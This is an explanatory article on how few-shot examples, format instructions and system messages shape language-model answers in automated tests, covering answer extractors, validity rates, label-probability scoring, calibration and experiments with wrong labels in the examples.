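# Few-shot examples and system instructions as controls on language model answers in automated evaluation

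## How an automated test turns a model's text into a label

In automated evaluation, software marks a language model's answers. Developers use it to compare models and track changes between versions, often over thousands of questions. Marking is easiest when each question has a short list of permitted answers, called the label set, such as the letters A to D in a multiple-choice exam, "positive" and "negative" for a film review, or four topic names for a news story. But a language model writes free text, which can fall outside this list. Evaluators try to keep answers within the list through the prompt, which is the text they give the model. They may state the permitted answers (a format instruction), put solved questions before the real one (few-shot examples), or put standing instructions in a dedicated part of the prompt (a system message).

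An answer can be one of the permitted labels and still be wrong. A model that replied "Business" to every news story would follow the format perfectly but, with four equally common topics, be wrong three times out of four. A single accuracy score combines following the format with choosing the right label, so it takes some care to find out which one a prompt has improved.

### Tokens, models and chat prompts

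Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the token picked is one that means "stop" or the text reaches a length limit.

A setting called temperature affects which token the software picks. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely token. If the model gives 60% to "Business", 30% to "Science" and 10% to "Tech" at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each figure and rescales the results to about 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token.

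A base model has learned only to continue text. Given a question, it may well produce another question, because lists of questions are common in its training data. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests paired with suitable replies. It usually responds to the request, but often in a full sentence with reasons, so software that expects one word has to find the answer inside the sentence. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, count this as a main difference between their study of four instruction-tuned models and earlier work on few-shot examples.

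A chat model receives a conversation as a single string of tokens. Software builds this string using a chat template, which adds special tokens to mark where the system message and each turn begin and end. The system message is part of the same string, and it has special influence only because the model was trained to treat text in that position as standing instructions. Some models have no place for a system message. For ChatGPT and Llama 2, Long and colleagues put the task instruction and the examples in the system message and the test item in the user's turn. For Mistral 7B and a completion-style version of GPT-3.5, which don't separate system and user text, they put everything in one prompt. Llama 2 often answered the examples as well as the test item, until the researchers added sentences marking where the examples began and ended. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues,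 2025) presented each example as an earlier exchange in the conversation, as if the model had already answered it.

### One news article and its prompt

AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic, is a common test with a small label set. TensorFlow's *ag news* page lists 120,000 training items, 7,600 test items and the labels World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) reprints one item, a Reuters report headlined "Intuit Posts Wider Loss After Charge". Intuit makes the tax program TurboTax, and the dataset labels the story Sci/Tech.

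A prompt for this article could look as follows. Its parts follow the order in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026), and the two example headlines come from a prompt that Long and colleagues print.

| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| System message: task and format instruction | Sort the news article by topic. The allowed topics are World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. Reply with one topic name and nothing else. |
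| System message: first example | Article: AOL Moves Beyond Passwords for Log-Ons. Category: Science/Technology |
| System message: second example | Article: Stampede kills five at railway station in Indian capital. Category: World |
| User's turn: test item | Article: Intuit Posts Wider Loss After Charge. The company behind TurboTax lost more money this quarter after writing down goodwill. Category: |

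The prompt has two examples, so its shot count k is 2. Without them it would be zero-shot. The prompt ends with "Category:" because a bare topic name follows that word in both examples, which makes a bare topic name a likely continuation. The examples show only two of the four topics, so without the format instruction a model would have to guess that "Business" was on the list.

### The answer extractor

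An answer extractor turns the model's text reply into a label. The extractor is a function φ: S → Y ∪ {⊥}, where S is the set of all finite token strings, Y is the set of labels, and ⊥ is Dwivedi and Soni's symbol for "no label found".

Their own extractor first checks whether the whole reply is exactly one of the four labels. If it is not, the code ignores capitals and searches for the first place where World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology stands as a separate expression. If that search fails too, the code returns "Unknown". Tracing the printed code by hand over six possible replies to the Intuit prompt gives these results:

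| Reply | Extractor returns | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Science/Technology | Science/Technology | right |
| Business | Business | wrong |
| The category is Business because the story concerns a loss. | Business | wrong |
| Sci/Tech | no label found | wrong |
| Finance | no label found | wrong |
| I would not call this Business. It is Science/Technology. | Business | wrong |

The reply "Business" matches a real prediction for this article in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, and the other replies are illustrations. Two replies are unfairly marked wrong. "Sci/Tech" is the dataset's own name for the correct topic, and the last reply also names the correct topic, but the search stops at the first label it finds.

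Extractors are easy to get slightly wrong, even in published work. Dwivedi and Soni say this extractor covers "Sci/Tech", but the printed pattern does not match it. They also report that an earlier version, which looked for a label anywhere in the reply, failed on a long sentence ending "I would classify this as: World". The earlier code as printed would find "World" in that sentence. Their limit of twenty tokens per reply would probably have cut the sentence off before its last word, in which case no extractor could have recovered the label. Their account of the failures does not quite fit their code, which is a reason to be cautious about the failure counts.

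Long and colleagues sort replies into three types. An out-of-space reply lies outside the label set, like "neutral" when the options are "positive" and "negative". An in-space-out-of-format reply expresses a permitted label in a form the extractor does not recognise, such as "no-entailment" when the script lists only "non-entailment" and "not entail". An in-space-in-format reply gives a permitted label in a recognised form, and only this type can be marked correct. In the table above, "Finance" is out of space, "Sci/Tech" is in space but out of format, and the other four replies are in space and in format.

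An in-space-in-format reply counts as a valid answer, whether or not it is correct, and the validity rate is the share of test items that receive one. The rate depends on the extractor as well as the model and the prompt. One more line of code in the extractor would make "Sci/Tech" valid with no change in the model. The measured effect of few-shot examples also depends on the prompt they are compared with. Long and colleagues used a zero-shot prompt for AG News that asked for the type of news without listing the four topics, and one reply placed a story about John Kerry under "Politics". That reply is out of space by their definitions, but it is a sensible answer to the question in the prompt. A prompt that omits the list leaves a lot of room for examples to help.

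If the marking software counts "no label found" as wrong, then

accuracy = validity rate × accuracy among valid answers.

If a model gives valid answers to 150 of the 200 items on a test, and 120 of those answers are right, its accuracy is 75% × 80% = 60%. If a better prompt makes all 200 answers valid and 80% of them are right, accuracy rises to 80%, although the model sorts articles no better than before.

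Some replies contain no answer for anyone to extract. Molfese and colleagues had people read replies to multiple-choice questions and give a reason whenever they marked one as having no valid answer. The reasoning might support C while the last line read "Answer: A", or the reply might pair the letter of one option with the text of another. Other replies were refusals, were off topic or were cut off at the length limit.

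### Two meanings of "hallucinated answer"

When people say a model hallucinates answers in a test, they can mean either of two errors. The model may give an invented label, which is an answer outside the label set, like "Finance" above, or a false valid answer, which is a wrong answer from inside the set, like "Business" for the Intuit story. Software can detect an invented label by checking the answer against the label set, but detecting a false valid answer requires comparing it with a reference label.

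A format instruction that lists the allowed labels helps prevent invented ones, but it gives the model no new information about whether a software company's quarterly loss is business news or technology news. It can even replace an invented label with one that is valid but wrong. For example, a model that would have written "Finance" may write "Business" after reading the list.

An answer is "false" here if it differs from the reference label, but reference labels can be disputed. For example, many careful readers would file a story about a quarterly loss under Business, even if its reference label is different. When a test's topics overlap, some of the valid answers counted as false will be reasonable readings of the text.

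### How few-shot testing became standard

Testing with a handful of examples became routine after *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper by Brown, Mann and colleagues that introduced GPT-3. It distinguishes zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts by the number of solved examples they contain, and none of them changes the model's weights. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) divides prompting in the same way. GPT-3 was a base model, and its few-shot prompts held as many examples as fitted in its context window, typically between 10 and 100.

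The examples in that paper both demonstrated the task and indicated the form of the answer. In the LAMBADA test, a model must predict the last word of a passage, but nothing in the passage indicates that exactly one word should follow, so a base model spreads its probability over longer continuations. Brown and colleagues recast the items as fill-in-the-blank exercises preceded by solved examples. Accuracy was 76.2% zero-shot, 72.5% with one example and 86.4% with several. They suggest that the model needs several examples to recognise the pattern. The zero-shot prompt had a different layout, so the ten-point gain from zero-shot to several examples combines the effect of the examples with that of the fill-in-the-blank format.

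*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the MMLU benchmark, which has 15,908 four-option questions on 57 subjects and five fixed examples per subject. Every prompt ended in "Answer:", and the researchers took whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the model's answer. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% with examples and about 37.7% without them, compared with 25% for random guessing. The method could return only those four letters, so a drop in invalid answers cannot explain the gain. The gain does not prove better knowledge either, because the examples may have helped GPT-3 match each letter to its option.

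### Three ways to obtain a label

MMLU's procedure is first-token scoring, the simplest case of comparing label probabilities. The evaluator takes the label with the highest probability as the continuation of the prompt, without generating any text. The probability of a label with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. Longer labels would score lower just because of their length, so Brown and colleagues mostly compared likelihood per token. The evaluator must also choose the words that stand for each label. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, call this mapping a verbalizer; in one of theirs, "It was great" stands for a positive review. Even a single-letter label can have its probability split, since a vocabulary may hold several nearly identical tokens for the letter, such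 as one with a leading space and one without. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes a special prompt ending that concentrates the probability on one of them.

In the Intuit example, the model generates text and the test then extracts a label from it. This method suits models that reason in text before they answer, which first-token scoring does not allow. The extractor can be a set of text patterns or a language model. *Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) used an early version of extraction by a language model. It let a model describe a document freely, for instance as a "journal", and then had the model map that word to the permitted category "written work".

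Constrained decoding lets the model generate text but blocks, at each step, every token that would lead outside the allowed answers. Like comparing label probabilities, it guarantees a valid answer, which may still be false.

The procedures can assign different labels to the same model's answer. Molfese and colleagues illustrate this with a question about desert environments whose correct answer is C. Without a format instruction, the model discusses low rainfall and concludes that the most probable answer "may be C". A human reader and a model-based extractor both record C, matching text patterns yields no label, and first-token scoring gives A. With a format instruction, the model replies "Answer: D", which is unambiguous but wrong, and all the methods record D. One example can't show how often this happens, but it does show that agreement between extractors doesn't mean the answer is correct.

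### Kinds of variance

Scores also vary between repeated runs of the same prompt on an unchanged model, which is called run-to-run variance. The obvious cause is random sampling at temperatures above 0. Long and colleagues generated text at temperature 1. Dwivedi and Soni set the temperature to 0 and treated each score as exact, but hosted models can still produce different results at that setting.

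Prompt-to-prompt variance comes from rewording or reformatting a prompt without changing the question. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) contains an AG News prompt that numbers the topics from 0 for World to 3 for Sci/Tech and ends each example with "Label=" and a digit. A person would see this as the same test as the one above, but a model may answer the two differently. Arora and colleagues call prompting brittle because small changes like this can shift predictions a good deal.

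Scores also vary with the choice and order of the examples. Min and colleagues ran AG News twenty times with GPT-2, a 2019 base model, combining four verbalizers with five random draws of sixteen examples. Ordinary label scoring averaged 34.0% accuracy, and the worst run scored 25.0%, no better than guessing. Because both the verbalizers and the examples varied, the average does not show how much each affected accuracy. Dwivedi and Soni fixed the order of their examples by topic, which removes order as a source of variation, but their scores hold only for that order.

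The random selection of test items adds further uncertainty to the measured accuracy. With 200 items and an accuracy near 90%, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points either way.

### The kinds of study

Researchers have studied these controls in several ways. Some use probability theory, without measuring any model, to work out how a longer prompt can and cannot be expected to change the chance of an invalid answer. Others put wrong or meaningless labels in the examples to separate what a model learns from them about the form of an answer from what it learns about the task. In multiple-choice and mathematics tests, researchers add and remove format instructions and examples to see whether making answers tidier lowers accuracy. Studies of text classification and automated grading, in which a language model judges another model's answer, use labels with overlapping meanings,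 which are often found in practical use.

Experiments on system messages can show whether a rule's position matters, provided its wording stays the same. Repeated runs and reworded prompts measure how much a model's answers vary, which is a poor guide to correctness because a model can make the same mistake every time. Comparisons with constrained decoding, which makes invalid answers impossible, show how far prompting falls short of that guarantee. The most direct evidence about correctness comes from studies that exclude invalid answers and count how many of the valid ones are wrong.

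## What probability theory predicts about constraining answers by prompt

Some of a prompt's effect on a test score is arithmetic and holds for any model. Suppose a model gives valid answers to 80 of 100 questions and gets 90% of those right, so it scores 72%. A better prompt then makes all 100 answers valid. If the original 80 answers stay the same and half of the 20 new ones are right, the score rises to 82%. However, accuracy among valid answers falls from 90% to 82%, and the number of valid but wrong answers rises from 8 to 18. Depending on which percentage they look at, readers could conclude that the model got better or worse, although its original 80 answers did not change.

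The gain depends on how often the newly valid answers are right. If the model guessed among four labels on those 20 questions, the score would be 77%. If it got 90% of them right, the score would be 90%. The second assumption seems optimistic, because the questions that drew invalid answers may well be the harder ones.

Tests handle invalid answers in different ways. *ARCH-B* (2026), a four-option test with 354 questions, counts them as wrong and reports the validity rate next to the accuracy. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) leaves them out of its metrics, which has little effect there because 98.5% of the answers were valid. Leaving them out can matter a lot when fewer answers are valid. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), one of 21 model runs had a validity rate of only 57.7%. At that rate, a model that got 90% of its valid answers right would score 52% if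 invalid answers counted as wrong.

*Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) reports both figures and warns against treating the figure for valid answers as an estimate for the full sample. Two models' valid answers can come from different questions, and Dwivedi and Soni note that failures may be more common in some topics than others.

Some answers are invalid for reasons that have little to do with format. For example, listing the allowed answers in the prompt does not help when a reply is cut off before it reaches one. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, gave mathematics problems to three Qwen and two DeepSeek models, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply. The Qwen models produced a final answer 88.4% of the time and the DeepSeek models 97.7%. The length limit accounted for 49 of the 52 missing Qwen answers.

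### How the validity rate creates variance

By the same arithmetic, rewording the prompt can change the score without changing how well the model chooses among the labels. If accuracy among valid answers stays at 90% while the validity rate varies from 60% to 100% across the evaluator's wordings, the score varies from 54% to 90%. A format instruction that kept the validity rate above 95% would narrow that range to 85.5% to 90%.

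Write the score as s = va, with v for the validity rate and a for accuracy among valid answers. For small changes,

Δs ≈ aΔv + vΔa.

Once v is close to 1, the first term can vary only slightly, so nearly all the remaining variance comes from a. Theory therefore predicts large gains in stability for models that often give invalid answers and small gains for models that rarely do.

Real models fall into both groups. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) compares verdicts given as codes with verdicts given as labels. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, a Llama model gave at least one invalid answer in 2.4% of cases with codes and 14.9% with labels. On another dataset, FEVEROUS, the rates were 14.0% with codes and 8.2% with labels. Each case includes several answers, so the rates per answer are lower. A Qwen model's rate never exceeded 0.2% in either format, so a better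 format instruction could barely reduce it.

How often answer extraction fails also depends on the test. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), an extractor built from text patterns failed on 0.1% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's replies on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on 25.2% of the model's replies on GPQA, a much harder science test.

### What renormalised label scores hide

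An evaluator can avoid invalid answers altogether by comparing label probabilities. Suppose the permitted answers are A and B, and the model gives probability 0.30 to A, 0.10 to B and 0.60 to all other text. Renormalising means dividing each label's probability by the total for all the labels:

P′(A) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75, and P′(B) = 0.10 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.25.

A renormalised probability of 0.75 for A looks like a fairly confident answer, but the model gave A only 0.30. Raw probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 would also renormalise to 0.75 and 0.25. Renormalising never changes which label is more probable, but it hides the fact that the model, writing freely at temperature 1, would have produced something other than A or B about 60% of the time.

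*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) measured the total probability that six models, including several versions of GPT-3, gave to the answer choices in multiple-choice questions. Renormalising discards this total, which is 0.40 in this example. On MMLU, showing the options without the question raised the average total from 0% to 67%, while accuracy changed by about six points. Adding the question raised the total by about three more points on average and accuracy by about twelve. The list of options therefore supplied most of the information about which answers were allowed, but less than the question did about which one was right.

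A higher total did not reliably improve accuracy. Two of the base models, GPT-3 Curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate with the prompts that gave the lowest totals. The two strongest models, both trained to follow instructions, did well only when the prompt listed the options.

### Competition between wordings of one answer

One question in CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", a good answer that is not listed, and give "whirlpool bath" less than "puddle". In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe this as different wordings of one idea competing for a fixed amount of probability.

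Their remedy is to divide an option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral text, such as "? the answer is:", and pick the option with the highest ratio. For example, suppose "puddle" has probability 0.010 after the question and 0.005 after the neutral text, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.004 and 0.0001. The ratios are 2 and 40, so the method picks "whirlpool bath". Dividing by the neutral probability keeps the method from rejecting a phrase just because it is rare.

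With the largest GPT-3 model and no examples, this raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 61.0% to 66.7%. But accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.7% on AG News, and from 73.5% to 63.3% on an easy set of science questions. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that the right answers to those science questions tend to be stock phrases, which are likely in any context.

Wiegreffe and colleagues later showed that competition from text outside the label set can change the winner only if that text's total probability is at least as large as the gap between the top two labels. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 cannot close the gap of 0.20, even if all of it belongs to other words for a puddle. In the example with A and B, the remaining 0.60 is more than large enough to close the gap.

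Lettered options and a single few-shot example brought the total probability on the labels close to 100% for all six models. This left little for the correction to fix, and it generally lowered accuracy for the two strongest models. Competition between wordings is now mostly a historical problem for tests that print lettered options.

### Biases that remain when every answer is valid

Accuracy can vary widely even when every answer is valid. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small GPT-3 model four labelled film reviews and had it label others as positive or negative. They compared only the probabilities of the two labels, so no answer could be invalid. Reordering the four examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

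They attribute the swings to three biases. The model tends to repeat the label that is most common in the examples (majority-label bias) and the labels nearest the end of the prompt (recency bias). It is also more likely to output words that were common in its training text (common-token bias). Recency bias can outweigh majority-label bias. When three positive examples were followed by a negative one, nearly 90% of the predictions were negative. In an example of common-token bias, GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist" in a test where the two categories were equally common.

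To measure the combined bias, Zhao and colleagues replaced the test item with contentless text such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but under one prompt "Positive" got 61.8%. Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the contentless text. A review that the model rates 60% positive then gets 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer changes to negative.

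On AG News with four examples, calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's average accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% and reduced the standard deviation across different sets of examples from 10.9 points to 1.3. Every answer was valid both before and after calibration, so the improvement came entirely from choosing better among the labels.

Min and colleagues tried a similar correction in their GPT-2 experiments, and average accuracy on AG News rose from 34.0% to 51.2%. Accuracy rose further, to 68.5% on average and 60.6% in the worst run, when they instead scored how probable the article was given each label, so that every label was compared on the same words. However, Liu (2026) reports in *In-Context Fixation* that a gap of 40 percentage points remained after calibration when all the examples carried the same label.

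Most of these figures come from base models, many of them several years old. They are good evidence that label scoring can go wrong in these ways, but they are little help in estimating how large the biases are in a current chat model.

### Examples and instructions as evidence about the task

Why should a few examples change a model's answers when its weights stay the same? Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that the model in effect infers which task the prompt belongs to. Documents in its training data have some underlying theme or structure, and predicting the next word well requires working out what it is. Few-shot examples then serve as evidence about the task. For a list of possible tasks, the formula is

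P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the tasks.

To see what this implies for valid answers, suppose a prompt with a news article could call for either one of the four AG News topics or a free description of the story. With no examples, the topic task has a probability of 20% and the description task 80%. A free description happens to be a valid label 10% of the time, and valid answers are right 80% of the time under either task. Each example with a topic name is five times as likely under the topic task as under the description task.

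| Examples | Probability of the topic task | Validity rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 28% | 22% |
| 1 | 56% | 60% | 48% |
| 2 | 86% | 88% | 70% |
| 3 | 97% | 97% | 78% |

The first example raises the score most, and the third adds much less. Accuracy among valid answers is 80% in every row, so the entire rise in the score comes from the validity rate. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) derives learning curves in the same way, from the initial probability of each task and the probability of an example under each task.

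Xie and colleagues prove a more general result. They assume that the model has learned its training distribution exactly, that the task occurs in that distribution, and that the examples provide enough evidence to outweigh the confusion caused by joining unrelated texts in one prompt. Under these conditions, the weight of every wrong task shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, and the model's error approaches the lowest possible for the task. Longer examples also help, because the inputs, like the labels, provide evidence about the task.

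In their simulations with small models and artificial text, accuracy rose with more and longer examples, except on tasks absent from the training data. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, perhaps because the prompt's unfamiliar layout was distracting at first. Reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. The simple calculation in the table cannot produce that effect, since multiplying the same factors in a different order gives the same result.

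In this account, a format instruction changes the initial probabilities. If listing the four topics raised the probability of the topic task from 20% to 90%, the validity rate would be 91% with no examples and 98% with one. The first example would then add 7 points instead of 32. So the theory predicts that instructions and examples partly substitute for each other when they carry the same information.

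*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) calculates how many examples an instruction is worth to an ideal predictor that has to learn five unknown numbers. A very precise instruction that certainly applies is worth about 106 examples. If there is a 10% chance that it describes the wrong task, its value drops to 4.7 examples, and making it more precise barely helps. Examples let the predictor check the instruction, so after 100 of them the instruction's value rises back to 83.5 examples.

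They also tested language models on estimating an average from a short list of numbers, with a precise hint in the prompt. An ideal predictor would gain as much from the hint as from about 35 examples. With reasoning off, no model got even a third of that benefit. With reasoning on, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B got the full benefit.

These tasks are numerical, so they carry over only loosely to labels. Still, a list of allowed labels in a test is almost certain to apply, so examples can add little about the form of the answer. Examples should add more where the instruction is vague, such as on the line between business and technology news.

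Researchers disagree about whether real models work this way. Liu found models putting 42–67% of their probability on nonsense words used as labels in the examples, and considers this inconsistent with the Bayesian account.

### The forced guess

A prompt can make a model choose a label even when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions in a four-option test and has to guess the rest at random. All of its answers are valid. It gets 60% right from knowledge and another 10% by luck, so the expected share of false answers is 30%. In general, if the model knows a share κ of the answers and there are m labels, the expected share is

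(1 − κ)(1 − 1/m).

With two labels it would be 20%, and with ten it would be 36%.

If the same model instead replies "I don't know" whenever it doesn't know the answer, and the extractor treats that reply as invalid, the validity rate falls to 60% and the false answers disappear. The score also drops, from 70% to 60%, so the prompt that produces more false answers scores higher. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) both argue that right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing in this way. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer would cancel the advantage here, because the 30 wrong guesses would lose exactly the 10 points that the correct guesses gained. Only experiments can show how well real models recognise what they don't know.

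A model that always picked option A instead of guessing at random would give the same answers on every run, but its expected share of false answers would still be 30% if each letter is correct equally often.

### What needs measuring

The score identity is true of every possible result, so it cannot predict any particular one. The example that opened this section assumed that half of the newly valid answers were right and that the other 80 answers did not change. To check these assumptions, an evaluator has to run both prompts on the same questions and compare the answers one by one. A format instruction could change an already valid answer from right to wrong, and an evaluator could not detect this from the two overall scores alone.

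The Bayesian account is similarly incomplete because it predicts the general shape of the curve but not the specific values. The initial 20% and the factor of five in the table are made up, and the real values will differ between models and tasks.

Theory also does not determine whether enforcing a format changes the answer itself. In *The Format Tax* (2026), software that blocked badly formatted output raised the share of validly formatted replies from 55.7% to 92.2%. The share of correct answers, counted regardless of format, fell from 57.3% to 55.7%.

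## Experiments that change the labels shown in the examples

The label "Business" after a story about a bank shows a model both what an answer looks like and which answer fits that kind of story. Researchers separate these effects by changing only the labels and keeping the example texts, layout and test items fixed. If wrong labels raise the validity rate as much as correct ones, valid answers depend on seeing label words, whether or not they are correct. If accuracy does not drop either, the model was not learning from the examples which label goes with which text.

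The table shows the main ways of changing the labels, applied to two invented headlines.

| Labels in the examples | "Bank reports record profit" | "Home side wins cup final" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Business | Sports |
| Drawn at random from the label set | World | Sports |
| Always wrong | World | Science/Technology |
| Swapped by a fixed rule | Science/Technology | Business |
| The same for every example | World | World |
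| Unrelated words | unanimity | wave |

Random draws are a milder change than they sound. In a two-label test, half of them are correct by luck.

### Random labels and random words

The best-known result comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) by Min, Lyu and colleagues. Min was also first author on the earlier noisy-channel paper. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples. They ran each model with both the usual comparison of label probabilities (the direct method) and noisy-channel scoring (the channel method).

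Replacing the correct labels with random ones from the label set lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Using random English words instead lowered scores by a further 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but made a difference of at most 2 points with the channel method, probably because the channel method never has to predict a label.

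Both methods consider only the permitted labels, so the 5 to 16 points measure how well the models chose among them and do not reflect invalid answers.

Later authors often overstate this work by citing it as evidence that the labels in examples hardly matter. On many of the classification datasets, several of the directly scored models did no better than guessing even with correct labels, so changing the labels could not lower their accuracy much. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model, lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong, and almost 14 points on a set of financial news sentences when the labels were random. Min and colleagues acknowledge later work by Kim and colleagues in which reversed labels lowered classification scores substantially.

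### Splitting the gain into three parts

Long and colleagues let their models write freely, to measure how examples affect both validity and the choice of label. They gave four instruction-tuned models five examples on nine datasets, covering sentiment, entailment between sentences, paraphrase, hate speech and topic. The models were ChatGPT, the completion-style GPT-3.5 (GPT-3.5 Instruct below), Mistral 7B and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Llama 2's safety training kept it from giving usable answers on the two hate-speech datasets, so its averages below cover the other seven.

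For each test item they compared the reply without examples to the reply with them, and divided the change in accuracy into three parts. With N items in the test:

label space = (right answers that replaced out-of-space replies − right answers that became out-of-space replies) / N

label format = (right answers that replaced replies in an unrecognised form − right answers that turned into such replies) / N

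discrimination = (wrong answers that became right − right answers that became wrong) / N

The discrimination formula counts only items with a valid answer both times. Here is how the formulas work on ten invented news items.

| Item | Correct label | Reply without examples | Reply with examples | Counts toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | World | World | World | nothing |
| 2 | Sports | Sports | Sports | nothing |
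| 3 | Business | Business | Business | nothing |
| 4 | Business | Business | World | discrimination, −1 |
| 5 | World | Business | World | discrimination, +1 |
| 6 | Science/Technology | Business | Business | nothing |
| 7 | World | Politics | World | label space, +1 |
| 8 | Business | Finance | Business | label space, +1 |
| 9 | Science/Technology | Finance | Business | nothing |
| 10 | Science/Technology | Sci/Tech | Science/Technology | label format, +1 |

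Accuracy rises from 4 in 10 to 7 in 10. Label space contributes 20 points of the gain and label format contributes 10. Discrimination contributes (1 − 1)/10 = 0 because the examples changed the model's choice on items 4 and 5, and the two changes cancel. Item 9 adds nothing to any part, although the model's answer changed from an invented label to a false valid answer. The number of false valid answers rises from two to three.

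The real results look much like this. These are the average contributions in percentage points.

| Model | Label space | Label format | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8.8 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.7 | 1.6 | −1.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 10.8 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The three parts should add up exactly to the gain in accuracy, because every item that changes between right and not right falls under one of them. The published figures don't quite match. ChatGPT's parts add up to 14.9 points, but its reported gain is 19.3, and most of the difference comes from two paraphrase datasets. Even if all the missing points belonged to discrimination, that part would be only 5.2 points, against 14.0 for the other two together. The main finding therefore holds, but the exact shares are uncertain.

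The average change was near zero, but many individual answers changed. Among the items where ChatGPT gave a valid answer both with and without examples, adding examples changed 13.1% from wrong to right and 10.4% from right to wrong. On one hate-speech dataset, 2.8% improved and 20.0% got worse. Long and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, so some answers would have changed between two runs of the same prompt even without added examples.

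On AG News, adding examples raised GPT-3.5 Instruct's validity rate from 74.1% to 91.2% and its accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. The share of items with a valid but false answer (validity minus accuracy) also rose, from 8.8% to 13.1%, and accuracy among valid answers fell slightly, from 88% to 86%.

### Examples with wrong labels

Long and colleagues then replaced every label in the examples with a wrong one. The validity rate still rose almost as much as it had with correct labels for ChatGPT (18.3 points, compared with 18.7) and Llama 2 (20.1, compared with 20.4). The difference was a little larger for GPT-3.5 Instruct (14.2 and 15.4) and Mistral (11.2 and 13.8).

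Accuracy fell more, with Mistral's gain from examples dropping from 8.9 points to 3.9 and Llama 2's from 17.0 to 13.1. The gains of the two OpenAI models fell by less than 2 points. The difference between the effects on accuracy and validity was clearest on TREC, where a model sorts questions into six types such as "entity" and "human being". Wrong labels cut ChatGPT's accuracy gain there from 21.4 to 12.1 points, but its validity rate rose by about 30 points with either correct or wrong labels. Names like "entity" are vague, so the model may have had more to learn from the examples about what they meant.

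Wrong labels can reduce accuracy much more than this. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) swapped the example labels by a fixed rule for eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, most of them instruction-tuned. With eight correctly labelled examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 92.5% on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and 85.6% on AG News. With swapped labels, it scored 47.4% and 43.9%. These scores exclude unrecognised replies, so the whole drop comes from replies that gave valid but incorrect labels.

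On AG News only 20.8% of the answers followed the swapped rule, so most of the wrong answers did not match the swapped label either. Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot learn to reverse the meaning of a label, and cites a "semantic override rate" of zero. That rate counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which is impossible because the swap always changes the label. The rate would therefore be zero for any model, so the accuracy figures are the useful evidence.

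### An instruction instead of examples

If examples work mainly by showing the permitted answers, a sentence listing those answers should work about as well. To test this, Long and colleagues added a format instruction to their basic prompt, for instance asking for either "entailment" or "non-entailment" as the label. The table gives average validity rates and accuracy among valid answers, the latter calculated from their averages.

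| Model | Measure | Basic prompt | Format instruction | Five examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Valid | 79.3% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| | Right among valid | 69% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | Valid | 81.1% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| | Right among valid | 73% | 74% | 76% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | Valid | 81.0% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 98.0% |
| | Right among valid | 79% | 79% | 77% | 78% |
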